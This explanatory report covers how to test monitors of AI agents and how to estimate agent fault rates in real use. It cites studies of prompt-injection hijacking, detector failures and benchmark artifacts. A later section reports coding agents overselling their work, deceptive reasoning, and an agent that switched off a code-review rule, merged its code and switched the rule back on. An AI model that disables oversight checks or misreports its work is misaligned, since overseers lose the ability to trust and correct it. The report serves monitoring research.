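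In their hypothetical example, a family doctor finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. In that study, 96% of positive results would be true (the PPV). About 10% of the doctor's own patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, and correcting for this lowers the PPV to 78%. The second report, on the general population, found a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 8%, which gives a PPV of only 50% for the doctor's patients. Correcting only for the infection rate, which corresponds to a monitor's fault rate, would therefore remove less than two-fifths of the error in the first report's PPV.

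The rates change because most diseases are a matter of degree and tests err mainly on borderline cases. The hospital study had few borderline cases because its patients were either clearly ill or being treated for something unrelated. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds that the TPR depends on how severe the disease is, and the FPR on which other conditions the healthy patients have. Agent faults also vary in severity. A monitor that catches an agent emailing a customer database to a stranger may miss an agent deleting a file the user probably wanted to keep.

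Some of a monitor's results may be better in real use than in testing. In one of Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, moving a test to a population with less disease lowered both the TPR and the FPR. A monitor may likewise raise fewer false alarms on routine office work than on ATBench, because Li and colleagues built many of that benchmark's safe runs to match unsafe ones.

If the TPR and FPR change by the same factor, the PPV at a given fault rate stays the same. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use the term spectrum bias only where the likelihood ratio changes too. If the company's TPR and FPR both halved, to 45% and 2.5%, the likelihood ratio would still be 18 and the PPV at a 1% fault rate would still be 15%, but the monthly gain would fall from $39,550 to about $19,500.

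### Rare attacks and suspicious-looking sound sessions

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven published evaluations of monitors that look for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal ones. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second source.

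Abbasi and colleagues then ran these tests on their own monitors. A fault in their study is a session in which an attacker hijacks the agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email. They trained most of the monitors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions. One was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, based on the agent's general behaviour and the tools it called. Its AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data and raised a false alarm on 19% of the sound sessions. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every true one.

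That figure depends on which sound sessions the monitor sees. About 27% of the sound sessions in the test were "hard negatives", which are harmless cases that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. The monitor raised false alarms on 38.7% of the hard negatives but only 11.8% of the ordinary sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the sound sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. If all the sound sessions stayed ordinary, the attack rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to reduce precision as much.

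### Unfamiliar tools

Agents often gain new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues also tested how monitors perform with tools absent from their training data. They hid the names of a growing share of the tools in the test sessions and compared three monitors.

| What the monitor uses | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | FPR, all familiar | FPR, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
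| Behaviour and tools called | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The monitors' ranking reverses completely, with the switch occurring when roughly half of the tool calls involve familiar tools. A developer who picked the best monitor on the original test could therefore end up with the worst one after a large update to the agent.

The two monitors that use tool names failed because they had never learned how to treat an unknown tool. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved the problem for the third monitor. Its AUROC with no familiar tools rose to 0.794, and its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The reversal may not be universal. When the researchers held out whole groups of tasks in a second benchmark, the first two monitors' ranking didn't consistently reverse.

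A threshold can fail even when the AUROC stays high. Another monitor, which read the text of every step, had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 on five areas of work left out of its training data. But its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three areas, and its TPR fell to 62% and 35% in the other two. Scores for faulty and sound sessions had moved up or down together, which barely affects their ranking but changes how many pass a fixed threshold.

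### A second benchmark

The largest drop came when the researchers trained monitors on AgentDrift and tested them on the AgentDojo benchmark, using recorded runs of five commercial models. All the monitors had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The same kinds of monitor reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task itself was learnable.

The best monitors had apparently learned patterns that came from how the benchmarks' makers generated the data. One monitor that used only word frequencies scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.52 on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and none of the benign ones, so a program that only searched for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998.

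After the move to AgentDojo, the logistic regression flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the benign ones. With those rates and the company's costs, it would never be the best option, because at any fault rate where it beat doing nothing, reviewing every session would be better.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. It needed no training on either benchmark, and with Llama 3.3 70B as its language model, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But at its standard setting, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 0.096. Results with Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied more:

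| Language model | Benchmark | TPR | FPR | PPV at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The TPR is nearly the same in all four rows, but Claude's FPR is eight times higher on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo. With the company's costs, Claude's break-even fault rate would be about 0.10% on sessions like AgentDojo's and 0.72% on sessions like AgentDrift's. All four versions would still be worth deploying at a 2% attack rate, because the company needs a precision of only about 2%.

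Reporting the AUROCs to three digits makes these results look more certain than they are. The AgentDojo test had only 392 benign runs, and the 95% interval for Claude's precision on it is 20% to 59%. AlignmentCheck's results on AgentDojo may be optimistic because Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had already evaluated it on that benchmark. The study also covers only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction.

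### Injected and natural faults

Natural faults are often too rare to test on, so researchers create faults deliberately. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. Most of the tests used injected faults, such as trapping an agent in a loop or corrupting what its tools returned. Across nine collections of runs, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of the loops but no more than 20% of the cases where the agent received the wrong document.

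Dubey ran agents 30 times without injecting faults to obtain natural failures. Eleven runs failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, made up a count in three, and blended retrieved material without support in one. The monitors caught one of the three made-up counts, and their AUROC for separating the failed runs from the others was 0.31 to 0.42.

With 11 failures and 19 other runs, a monitor that ranked runs at random would usually score between about 0.28 and 0.72. The result is therefore consistent with guessing and doesn't show that the monitors did worse than chance. Dubey also made the agents' choices more random than usual to provoke failures. Even after being recalibrated for this, a monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, so natural faults may not be the only reason for the poor results.

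A follow-up study needed at least ten runs with made-up figures to support any claim about detection, but found only two in 55 runs. Dubey found nine across all 175 runs without injected faults, so at that rate collecting ten would take about 200 runs. Simple checks worked better on some natural failures. A five-line program that looked for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven runs that had stopped early, with no false alarms in 30 runs.

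Changing the agent's model also invalidated the results. Dubey calibrated a monitor on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. When Llama 3.1 8B did the same tasks with the same injected faults, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.53 and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's runs, its AUROC was 0.89. A developer who upgrades the agent's model should therefore treat the monitor's old TPR and FPR as out of date.

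*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample, with 1,191 runs by five agents on simulated retail and airline tasks, but every run contains an injected fault, so the sample has no natural faults. The researchers made a tool return false information, such as a message that a booking had changed when it hadn't. They recorded whether the agent relied on it and whether the agent first saw evidence to the contrary.

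The automated judges often flagged errors in the environment as mistakes by the agent. One language-model judge wrongly reported a mistake in 5 of 32 runs with no injected error, and in 16 of 20 runs where the agent saw injected false information but didn't rely on it. A set of rules learned from the database raised no false alarms in 40 runs without an injected error, but raised them in 29 of 32 runs where the agent saw false information and didn't rely on it. If agents handled a tool error correctly in 10% of a company's sessions without agent mistakes, those rules would have a false positive rate (FPR) of about 9%, but a test using only sessions without tool errors would have measured it as zero.

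The share of mistakes that a judge caught depended on how the agent worked. The judge, adapted from AgentRx, a system for diagnosing agents' failures, caught at least 90% of mistakes when contrary evidence appeared somewhere in the run, and 9% when it never did. In the test with the false booking confirmation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra relied on the false information in every run that He and colleagues could evaluate. DeepSeek never saw the contrary evidence, while Terra saw it in 22 of 25 runs, usually too late. At its average rates, the judge would catch about 80% of Terra's mistakes and 9% of DeepSeek's, even though the fault was the same.

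*DataTrace* (2026), one small study, directly compares how well language models find the root causes of injected and natural faults in data pipelines. Three models found 43%, 19% and 11% of the injected causes, and 70%, 45% and 10% of the natural ones. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and there were only ten natural incidents. The two sets also had no fault types in common. At most, this suggests that injected faults can help a developer choose between models. It doesn't support using a TPR measured on injected faults to estimate the TPR on natural ones.

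### The unit and timing of an alarm

Even if the sessions don't change, a test can measure something other than what the developer will use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes that testers fix eight things in advance: what the monitor predicts, what information it may use, which cases count as the same case, when it reads the score, what unit an alarm applies to, which monitor it must beat, how they set the threshold, and what burden alarms impose.

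It matters whether a false alarm limit applies to each action or to a whole session, because false alarms build up over the actions in a session, as they do over repeated attempts at a task, and the developer then has to raise the threshold. Gao tested the effect of repeated attempts on AgentDojo. With one attempt per task and a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, a monitor that read the visible text caught 5 of 14 hijacked cases. With ten attempts per task and the threshold reset to meet the same limit, it caught 2 of 38.

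Monitors also differ in when they score the agent, which affects how much a true alarm helps. Gao's monitors score the agent after it has read the planted instructions but before its next action, while Abbasi and colleagues score finished sessions.

A run may also end too soon after a fault begins for the monitor to catch it. On 1,882 runs from another research project, Dubey's main monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. In 61% of the failed runs, at most three steps remained after the fault began. When at least nine steps remained, the monitor caught 51% of failures.

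### Tests with too few cases

Gao also ran two prospective tests, fixing the monitors, thresholds and minimum sample sizes before looking at the results. Neither test reached its minimum sample size. The AgentDojo test needed 40 cases with a successful hijack and had 38. One monitor, which read the model's internal activity, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

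For the main monitor of this type, Gao set another threshold on 100 sound cases to keep false alarms below 10%. In the test, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the two sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The false alarm rate therefore seems to have risen between the tasks Gao used to set the threshold and new tasks from the same benchmark.

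The second test, on agents using business software through a web browser, had only 23 independent sound cases for setting a threshold. To see why this is too few, suppose a threshold really has an FPR of α. The chance that m independent sound cases all stay below it is (1−α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the FPR is no higher than α, even with a threshold above every score observed, the developer needs

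(1−α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1−α)

This gives 29 sound cases for an FPR of 10% and 59 for 5%. With 23, Gao's procedure did not set any threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.87. A developer who needs an FPR of 0.1% because only about one case in 1,000 has a fault would need almost 3,000 sound cases, though these are easy to collect when faults are rare.

### What a shift would cost the company

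The company's monitor may have a higher FPR or a lower TPR in real use than in its test. The table shows how this would change the break-even rate π* and the rate above which reviewing every session is better than using the monitor.

| TPR and FPR in real use | PPV at a 1% fault rate | π* | Full review is better above | Monthly gain at 1% | Monthly gain at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 5%, as tested | 15% | 0.12% | 15.9% | $39,550 | $3,510 |
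| 90% and 10% | 8.3% | 0.23% | 15.2% | $34,600 | −$1,480 |
| 50% and 5% | 9.2% | 0.22% | 3.6% | $19,550 | −$490 |
| 50% and 10% | 4.8% | 0.42% | 3.5% | $14,600 | −$5,480 |

Doubling the FPR and cutting the TPR to 50% have almost the same effect on π*. But at a fault rate of 1%, the lower TPR costs far more than the higher FPR, and it makes full review the better choice at a much lower fault rate. At a fault rate of 5%, the monitor as tested would earn the company about $220,000 a month. With a TPR of 50%, it would earn $120,000, less than the $155,000 from reviewing every session.

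If the company knew that its fault rate was about 1%, it could deploy the monitor without knowing which row applies, because the monitor is the best option in all four rows. At a fault rate of 0.2%, any of the three shifts would turn a small gain from the monitor into a loss.

### What a test report must state

A developer can use a test to support a deployment decision only if the report on it states:

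- what counts as a fault, whether the rates are per action, session or task, how long the sessions were, and whether alarms came before or after the harm;
- the number of true alarms, false alarms, missed faults and correctly ignored sessions, at a threshold that the testers fixed beforehand;
- where the faults and the sound sessions came from, with a separate TPR for each type of fault and a separate FPR for each type of sound session;
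- which agent, model and tools the test used, and how many of the tools were new to the monitor;
- how the monitor did on sessions from a source that its makers hadn't used to build it.

Counts are more useful than an AUROC or a precision figure because readers can use them to calculate the TPR, the FPR and their confidence intervals. Separate rates for each type of session let developers adapt the results to their own traffic. For example, Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression had an FPR of 11.8% on ordinary sessions and 38.7% on hard negatives. A developer who expects 5% of sound sessions to be hard negatives can calculate a weighted average FPR of 13.1%, which gives a precision of 10.7% at a 2% attack rate. Separate rates can also show where false alarms are concentrated. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-based monitor's FPR was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving the chat service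 Slack, although the 14% comes from only two false alarms.

Even a complete report covers only other people's sessions or the developer's own earlier ones. Abbasi and colleagues advise checking the threshold on local traffic before trusting the alarms. Shadow mode is an easy way to learn early that the test results may not hold. If the company's monitor, with its tested FPR of 5%, raised alarms on 12% of real sessions, either faults would be far more common than 1% or the FPR would have risen. Staff could find out which by reviewing a random sample of the alarms.

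## Estimating the fault rate in real use

The company in the invented example should deploy its monitor if between 0.12% and 15.9% of its sessions contain a fault. It only needs to know whether the rate falls between those limits, not the exact rate. The most reliable way to find out is to have people read a random sample of real sessions. Counting the monitor's alarms takes less work but works badly when faults are rare.

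### A random audit by hand

Suppose staff draw 500 sessions at random from last month's 10,000, read them in full and find five faults. The estimated fault rate is 5/500, or 1%. The usual exact interval (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. It excludes any fault rate at which the chance of finding five or more faults, or of finding five or fewer, would be below 2.5%.

A Bayesian interval is almost the same. If every fault rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after x faults in n sessions the fault rate has a Beta(x+1, n−x+1) distribution. The animal-health consultancy Ausvet uses this form in its calculators. For five faults in 500 sessions, 95% of the distribution lies between 0.4% and 2.3%. The starting assumption matters more in small audits. After 50 sessions with no faults, the mean of the distribution is still 1.9%.

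Both intervals lie well inside the company's range, so this audit would justify deploying the monitor, provided its TPR and FPR are no worse in real use.

If the audit finds no faults, the rate could still be above zero. As with the sound cases needed to set a threshold, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which n clean sessions would have only a 5% chance:

(1−π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

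By the rule of three, finding no faults in 300 sessions puts the upper limit on the fault rate at 1%, and finding none in 1,000 puts it at 0.3%. To show that the rate is below the break-even rate of 0.12%, the company would need about 2,500 sessions without a fault. Reading them at ten minutes each would take over 400 hours, so the company should first decide whether the answer is worth that much time. If the audit found one fault, the upper limit would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of sessions, and the company would have to read about 3,900 sessions.

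Showing that the rate is above break-even takes far less work. Three faults in 300 sessions give a 95% lower limit of 0.27%.

These calculations assume that sessions are independent, but faults cluster. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. After a session in which the developer objected to something the agent did, the next session in the same repository also had an objection 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Five hundred sessions from three customers therefore give less information about the fault rate than 500 from a hundred customers. The company should sample across all its users and calculate the interval by resampling users instead of sessions.

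Auditors also make mistakes. Two experts in the same study agreed on whether a problem was genuine in 194 of 200 cases, but they agreed on how much damage a problem had done in only 71 of 100. If auditors recognise only 80% of faults, finding none in 2,500 sessions puts the upper limit on the fault rate at 0.15% instead of 0.12%.

### Why the alarm rate is not the fault rate

The monitor can read all 10,000 sessions, so a developer may be tempted to treat the share with an alarm as the fault rate. But the alarm rate includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults:

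alarm rate = π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR

For the company's monitor, the flag rate equals the fault rate only when the fault rate is 33%, because the number of false alarms then equals the number of missed faults.

Solving the equation for π gives

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). That paper showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Researchers now use the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval.

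Suppose the company's monitor raises 560 alarms in 10,000 sessions. The estimate depends heavily on the FPR that the company assumes:

| Assumed FPR | Calculation | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.6 / 86 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 0.6 / 85 | 0.7% |
| 6% | −0.4 / 84 | −0.5% |

A fault rate can't be negative. The estimate in the last row is negative because an FPR of 6% would produce about 600 false alarms, more than all the alarms the company saw. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a result below zero means the assumed error rates are inconsistent with the data. The company shouldn't round it up to zero and conclude that its agent never makes mistakes. The real FPR may be lower than 6%, or the month may have had unusually few false alarms by chance.

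### When faults are rarer than false alarms

An error of one percentage point in the FPR moves the company's estimate by about 1.2 points. That hardly matters if faults occur in 30% of sessions, but if they occur in 1%, it can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. An error in the TPR is less serious because it only scales the result. If the real TPR were 50% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 0.7% to 1.3%.

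The company's estimate of the FPR could be wrong even if real sessions perfectly resemble its test set. The estimate comes from 250 false alarms in 5,000 sound sessions, so it has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. After also accounting for chance variation in the month's alarms, the estimated fault rate is 0.7%, with a 95% interval from −0.2% to 1.6%, which includes the break-even rate. More traffic would narrow this interval only a little. To measure the FPR to within 0.1 points, the company would need about 180,000 sound sessions, far more than the 2,500 it would have to read by hand in a clean audit.

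Counting alarms at a stricter threshold gives a more precise estimate of the fault rate. At the very strict threshold from the company's earlier test, the TPR was 40% and the FPR 0.1%. If the real fault rate is 0.7%, the margin of error at that threshold is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 at the current one. However, the company would then depend more on a TPR it measured on faults its own staff had assembled.

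The correction is also unstable if the monitor is weak. It divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference magnifies every error, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the two rates are equal, the alarm rate contains no information about the fault rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has the advantage of not assuming that the fault rate is the same in testing and real use. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the correction with a method that calibrates a judge's scores directly. The calibration method gave intervals nine times narrower, but its estimates were off by up to 14 percentage points when the mix of good and bad answers changed. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. That is very good for comparing chatbots, but 0.7 points is as large as the company's estimated fault rate.

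*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) demonstrates a good way to calculate the interval. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, its TPR was 61/70 and its FPR was 3/94. The researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for the TPR and FPR from their likely ranges, and recalculated the correction. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A developer could do the same by resampling users instead of papers. But three errors in 94 are consistent with an FPR from 0.7% to 9%, so a calibration set of that size is too small to measure a fault rate near 1%.

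The correction requires exact error rates, which are very hard to obtain, according to Bristol Vaccine Centre, which publishes software for it. For agent monitors, this is partly because there are too few realistic sessions with known faults. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helps reduce this shortage with 10,919 labelled agent transcripts.

### Checking sessions without an alarm

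Most teams review only the sessions that set off an alarm. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that medical researchers similarly usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who test positive. Reviewing only alarms causes verification bias, because nobody counts the faults the monitor missed. If the company reviews all its alarms and finds 90 faults, there may have been 100 faults, of which the monitor caught 90%, or 450, of which it caught 20%. The 90 true alarms show only that at least 0.9% of sessions were faulty.

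The remedy is to audit random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged sessions, and to weight each result by the size of its group:

π = (share flagged × fault rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × fault rate among unflagged)

Suppose the company again has 560 alarms in 10,000 sessions, and staff read 200 sessions from each group.

| | Sessions | Audited | Faults found | Faults per audited session | Estimated faults |
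|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 560 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 84 |
| **No alarm** | 9,440 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 94 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 400 | 32 | | 178 |

The estimated fault rate is 1.8%. The unweighted rate, 32/400 or 8%, is far too high because alarms were overrepresented in the audit.

More than half of the estimate comes from the two faults found in the unflagged sample, because each represents 47 faults in the month, while each fault in the flagged sample represents about three. The estimate would have been 0.8% if staff had found no faults in the unflagged sample and 2.3% if they had found three. The exact confidence interval for two faults in 200 sessions is 0.12% to 3.6%, so the number of missed faults could be anywhere from 11 to 337.

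The audit also provides estimates of the monitor's TPR and FPR in real use. The monitor caught an estimated 84 of 178 faults, a TPR of 47%, but the number of missed faults is uncertain, so the true TPR could be anywhere from 20% to 88%. The 476 false alarms imply an FPR of 4.8%, close to the 5% from the test. The TPR, however, is probably lower than it was in the test. The company could not have learned this by reviewing more alarms, because missed faults don't raise alarms.

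Splitting the reviews evenly between alarms and unflagged sessions is convenient, but the margin of error, 1.3 percentage points, is no better than that of 400 sessions drawn from all traffic. The margin is smallest when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to its size times √(p(1−p)), where p is its fault rate. In the example, that means reviewing about 70 alarms and 330 unflagged sessions, which reduces the margin to 1.1 points. The company can also divide the unflagged sessions by score and read more of those just below the threshold, as long as it weights each group correctly and includes some sessions with very low scores.

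If the company has already audited a random sample of all its traffic, it can use the monitor to make a smaller improvement to the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which adjusts the audited fault rate by a fraction of the difference between the alarm rate in all traffic and the alarm rate in the sample. If alarms are more common in the sample than in all traffic, faults probably are too, so the method lowers the estimate. With the company's monitor and a fault rate of 1%, this would reduce the number of reviews needed by at most about 13%.

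### Severe misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

The most relevant published measurement is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* by the research organisation Transluce, which also posted it on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. The study covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Somewhat more than half came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

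Transluce looked for two kinds of fault. In "overselling", the agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its work without permission. In one session, a rule required a reviewer's approval before the agent could merge its code into the main version. The agent switched off the rule, merged the code and switched the rule back on.

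Claude Opus 5 judged each session using a detailed rubric. It decided whether the fault was present, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant, such as inventing test results, or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. The researchers tested the rubric on 100 random sessions, compared its results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and rewrote it several times. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then checked every severe case. It had to make the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again.

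| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |

Transluce doesn't report a TPR or FPR for the judge. If there were no severe faults at all, every severe verdict would be a false alarm, so an FPR of 1.9% for monitor evasion and 1.8% for overselling would be enough to produce the SWE-chat results. That is about one mistake in every 54 sound sessions, and many of the monitors in earlier sections did worse. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 1.9% shows how much depends on the missing figures:

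| Judge's FPR | Real rate if TPR is 80% | Real rate if TPR is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

An FPR as high as 1.9% is unlikely, because the judge would then have wrongly reported about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion in Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, and it reported one at most. But the public sessions may be harder to judge, because more of them contain explicit rules about reviews. The TPR is probably well below 100%, since the rubric required the judge to treat unclear cases as not severe. The real fault rate could therefore be higher or lower than 1.9%.

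The second model's check is reassuring but can't replace labels from people. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells evaluation software, describes a test in which a simple program flagged nine rule violations by a coding agent and a language-model judge agreed. Seven of the nine were false, which the company discovered only by reading the records. A developer who used Transluce's rubric with a different judge might also get a different rate. When Apollo Research had 16 language models rate the severity of faults in 2,904 coding-agent runs, some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistently gave harsher scores than others.

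The 1.9% rate also depends heavily on one user, who accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. This may be because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. Many other sessions had no review process for the agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9%.

For a developer, the gap between the two groups of sessions matters at least as much as the rates. At the hypothetical company's costs, its monitor would clearly be worthwhile if the fault rate were 1.9%. In Transluce's own traffic, severe monitor evasion was probably too rare to justify the monitor, and severe overselling, at about 0.1%, was close to the break-even rate.

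### Other published rates

Tang and colleagues' sessions overlap with Transluce's, because 5,785 of them also came from SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues counted a fault only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 such episodes, and a second pass by the same model rejected almost half of them, leaving 16,118. In many of the rejected cases, the first pass had flagged something that the developer hadn't complained about, or had attributed a fault to the agent without access to the relevant files. Experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of those to be genuine. A fault rate based on a judge's first pass alone could thus be nearly twice as high as one based on checked episodes.

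The same data give very different fault rates depending on which faults are counted and whether the rate is per message or per session. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user message in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools. Their figures on consecutive sessions give a rough rate per session. The chance of a fault was 51.9% after a session with a fault and 33.6% after a session without one. If the share of sessions with a fault, π, stays steady, then π = 0.519π + 0.336(1−π), which gives about 41%. But only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, so at most 0.05% of sessions contained one. That is below the company's break-even rate of 0.12%, which assumes that catching a fault saves $500. If preventing hard-to-reverse damage saved $5,000, the break-even rate would be about 0.012%, and the monitor would be worth running for those faults alone. The count of 11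 is rough, because GPT-5.4 agreed with experts on the severity of damage only 64% of the time.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none triggered the highest level. This is an alarm rate of at most one in 10,000. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees are likely to report the most obvious faults, so this is weak evidence of how many subtle ones it missed.

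According to AEI, an American think tank that cites OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI's monitor had a precision of 81% and a TPR of 84%. If these percentages are alarm rates and the precision applies to the same responses, multiplying by 0.81 and dividing by 0.84 gives the real rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, which are close to the alarm rates because the false alarms and missed cases almost cancel out.

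| Source | Rate | Unit | Definition of a fault | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, SWE-chat | 1.9% and 1.8% | Session | Severe monitor evasion; severe overselling | Model judge with a rubric |
| Transluce, own sessions | 0.0% and 0.1% | Session | The same | The same |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.132 and 0.051 | User message (editor; command line) | Developer corrected the agent or objected | Model extraction and a second pass |
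| Tang and colleagues | about 41% | Session | The same | Derived from consecutive sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | at most 0.05% | Session | Damage that is hard to reverse | Model labels, 64% accurate on severity |
| SecurityBrief New Zealand, on OpenAI | at most 0.01% | Coding run | Moderate-severity alert | Unadjusted count of alerts |
| AEI, on OpenAI | 4.8% and 2.1% | Response (o3; GPT-5-thinking) | Deceptive reasoning | Monitor of the model's reasoning |

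These rates range from under 0.01% to about 41%, in large part because the researchers counted different things, so a developer can't use any of them in place of their own rate. They are most useful for planning an audit. A developer who expects a rate near 2% can start with a few hundred sessions, while one looking for irreversible damage will need thousands or a monitor with a very low FPR.

Benchmark results and lists of incidents are even less suitable for estimating the fault rate in real use. In the AgentS4D benchmark, 66% of 6,560 runs finished the task but behaved unsafely in the process, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this is not a rate of incidents in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* gives a similar warning about its deliberately difficult tests.

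Incident lists don't give a fault rate because they don't count the sessions in which a fault could have occurred. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, includes 24 cases from public sources with no such count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also counts a whole attack campaign as one record, however many victims it had. A developer can still use such lists to decide which faults to look for and to estimate how much harm those faults do.

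### When to repeat the audit

An estimate applies only to the agent, tools and users that the audit covered. In Tang and colleagues' data, the episode rate fell by about eight per 1,000 user messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of this decline may reflect the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message. Over the same period, violations of developers' explicit instructions grew as a share of all episodes, in both editors and command-line tools. A monitor that catches faulty code well but often misses ignored instructions would therefore have become less useful, even if its TPR for each kind of fault had stayed the same.

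Switching to a new model can change the fault rate suddenly. In Transluce's SWE-chat sessions, the share with overselling ranged from 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17% for Claude Opus 4.7. Users gave the models different tasks, and each figure comes from fewer than 50 sessions, so the figures don't show how switching between these models would change a developer's fault rate. The developer has to measure that directly. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on traffic resembling real use before releasing the model. Estimating rates this way is harder for an agent, because a new model may take actions whose results aren't in the recorded session. Trying the new model on a small share of real sessions avoids this problem.

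A developer should repeat the full audit whenever the agent gets a new model, new tools or permissions, a new group of users, or a new kind of task. A serious fault that the monitor missed is also a good reason to repeat it.

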